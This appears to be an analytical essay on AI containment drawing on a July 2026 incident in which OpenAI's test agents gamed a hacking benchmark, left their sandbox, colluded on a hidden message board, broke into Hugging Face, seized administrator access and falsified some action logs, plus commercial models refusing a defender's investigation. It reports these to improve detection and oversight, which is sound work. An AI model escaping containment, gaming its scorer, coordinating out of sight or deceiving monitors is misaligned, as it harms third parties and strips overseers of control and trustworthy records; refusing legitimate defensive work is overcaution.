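An exercise is a poor way to predict who would win. People have to decide what the AI does, and they can't think of everything a superintelligence would, so the AI's success in the game depends on what the designers and players already believe about such systems. When experienced people judge that they have lost, this is some evidence of what informed people expect, but very little evidence of what an AI could do. Even that judgment could be too optimistic, since a real superintelligence might find a method that nobody in the room had considered.

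A two-hour discussion is also weak evidence of how long real decisions take. Players know that nobody will die if they recommend cutting off the power, and they don't have to find the person who can do it. Governments could measure part of the delay directly, for example by picking a data center in another country without warning and timing how long it takes to reach somebody with the authority to disconnect it.

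### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident provides actual response times, though only for companies. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, running them as agents in isolated environments with some of the usual safeguards turned off. Training had made one of the models, which OpenAI never intended to release, unusually persistent.

The test, called ExploitGym, asks each agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. Some of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave one another messages on an internal service that supplied software packages, and they used weaknesses in that service to reach the internet.

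In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, so the numbers are approximate.

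The agents used previously unknown software flaws and login credentials that people had accidentally left on the public internet. OpenAI's technical report says they went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several in under 13 hours. Most of their 17,600 recorded actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), but an attacker that usually fails can still move quickly if it can make thousands of attempts. Fortune also quotes an account that the agents only simulated destructive commands to the cloud service.

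The table combines the companies' accounts of what happened.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used the message board and reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed an agent doing both, but the tests continued |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the package service | Staff investigated an alert and advised that there was no need to stop the test |
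| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the known flaws and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–16 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and removed the intruder, without knowing whose it was |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster | OpenAI received an alert and began stopping the tests |
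| 20–21 July | No further attack reported | The companies connected the two incidents, and OpenAI told the public |

It isn't entirely clear who stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company removed the intruder and rebuilt the affected machines. But many of the agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. OpenAI didn't begin to stop the remaining tests until a week later, after the agents had turned to OpenAI's own systems.

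Hugging Face relied heavily on language models to pick out the attack from ordinary activity and reconstruct more than 17,000 events. It finished in hours what would usually have taken days. This is good evidence that defensive AI can help people keep up with a fast but fairly clumsy attacker. But the leading commercial models refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from a hacker, so Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. A playbook should probably require defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves beforehand, particularly if the plan might cut them off from commercial ones.

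### How the time was lost

OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert on 19 July at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, over five and a half hours later. In that time, according to OpenAI's timeline, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, and created an administrator account. A more hostile AI might have used those credentials to keep staff from seeing what it was doing.

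Far more time passed before the alert. By then, the agents had been back on the internet for eleven and a half days, and had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers almost eight days earlier. An AI that doubled every six hours, as in the earlier illustration, would not quite have doubled once between the alert and the response, but it could have doubled 46 times before the alert if it had found enough hardware. Faster decisions would have helped, though much less than earlier detection.

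Verma (2026) makes a similar argument for the Institute for Security and Technology in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*. Companies quickly locked down their systems after the summer's incidents, but Verma argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do, and that people can't contain what they can't see. If so, governments that spend their effort on shutdown powers may be focusing on the wrong part of the problem, because a shutdown switch is useless until someone knows there is a reason to use it.

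The incident supports this argument only in part, because people at OpenAI did see warning signs. One team noticed unusual behavior in late May. On 27 June, 22 days before the company stopped the tests, responders traced an alert to the message board and the package service and decided that the test could continue. In early July they found that somebody had taken control of the service, repaired it, and restarted the tests within days. Better sensors would not have helped much if staff had still treated such signs as an ordinary security problem. OpenAI concedes that some of the signs should have led to an earlier response, and that the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand why the message board mattered. Detection was the bottleneck if the term includes understanding the evidence and telling the right people.

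Attribution was slow too. On 17 July, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, and it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. The companies made the connection on 20 July, after OpenAI found credentials among the agents' files that Hugging Face recognized as its own. That was at least four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack, even though both companies were cooperating and had good records. The week that attribution takes in RAND's scenario seems optimistic for two governments that suspect each other.

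### Reopening too early

OpenAI's repair of the package service in early July was a small-scale attempt at containment that failed quickly. The company removed the message board, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it knew about. Less than two days after the rebuilt service started, agents had found another flaw and were back on the internet. Some of them ran on a model that had been in training while the earlier message board existed, and removing the board did not change what that model had learned.

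A similar problem appeared on 19 July, when agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access. Leftover files were enough to help another system in this case, although critics of containment usually worry about dormant copies of the AI. Before lifting containment, governments would therefore have to look for stolen credentials and hidden tools as well as copies of the model.

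By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down everything involving the family of internal models. They then found another version of the model, which had been receiving little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. They had missed it even though it wasn't hiding and was on the company's own systems, which the company fully controlled. This lends some weight to the objection that a search for every copy of a rogue AI would miss a few, though a company searching for a hostile model would presumably look harder.

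### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's new monitor addresses the late detection. OpenAI wants it to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. OpenAI addresses the hesitation by requiring staff to pause an activity unless they can dismiss the alert within 30 minutes. It is also building a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds to a page, and says it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

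The rule's main strength is that it makes pausing the default when people are unsure. In June, the test continued because responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would pause after a similar alert at the highest level unless they could show that the alert was false. Had the same rule applied to the alert on 19 July, staff would have paused the tests by 12:33, before the agents reached the 956 secrets at about 14:43.

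That would have saved about five hours, while better detection might have saved nine days. OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may well be true, but it is easier to recognize an attack after studying it for a month. The company used what it had learned from the incident to improve the monitoring tools for its review, so their success on the same records is weaker evidence of how they would do against an unfamiliar attack.

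The monitor also depends on agents writing down what they are really doing. Fortune (2026) notes that research by Anthropic and others has found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its motives. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told the magazine that the company designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions. In July, the agents were mostly very open about their plans, but they worked on ways to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its monitors read. A system that knew about the monitor and tried to deceive it might be more successful.

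The 30-minute rule is a simple form of pre-authorization, and a containment playbook could include a similar rule. If nobody could dismiss an alert in time, the people on duty would already have permission to act. But OpenAI loses only some computing time and a few days of research when it pauses an experiment by mistake. A government that closed a commercial data center could interrupt payments and hospital services, and states already have strong reasons to hesitate. They are more likely to accept this default for narrow measures, such as isolating one building for a few hours, than for a national shutdown.

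OpenAI worked on prevention while it prepared to respond. The company paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for its newest models and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards. It also found that the models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. Safeguards the company already had might therefore have prevented most of the harm, with much less effort than any response.

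### What the incident did not test

The agents depended on OpenAI's computers throughout. The company could end their runs, and its technical report describes no attempt by the agents to copy their model elsewhere. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how people would stop an AI that could pay for its own servers or had spread to machines its developer didn't control. The agents were also trying to pass a test, not to survive a shutdown, although they left tools behind and regained access after a repair.

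No government had to order anything or ask another country for help. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, The National (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the company had told the White House or federal cybersecurity agencies. The FBI declined to comment. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement but could not yet say whose agents were responsible. If the affected servers had belonged to a Chinese company, American and Chinese officials would have needed to know much sooner, and the two countries had no AI incident channel at the time.

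AI companies have since started preparing for something worse. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), citing Curi's October report, says executives were rehearsing how the public and Washington might turn against them, most likely after a major cyberattack. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, the scenarios include a rogue AI disrupting banks, telecommunications, or power and water supplies, and many people in the industry expect a major incident within six to 12 months.

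That forecast shows that company leaders take the danger seriously, but it is weak evidence about when an incident will happen. Rehearsing answers to angry senators may not make a company any faster at finding its own agents on somebody else's servers. It would be more useful for companies to rehearse the first few hours with the cloud providers and governments they would have to call, including at least one abroad.
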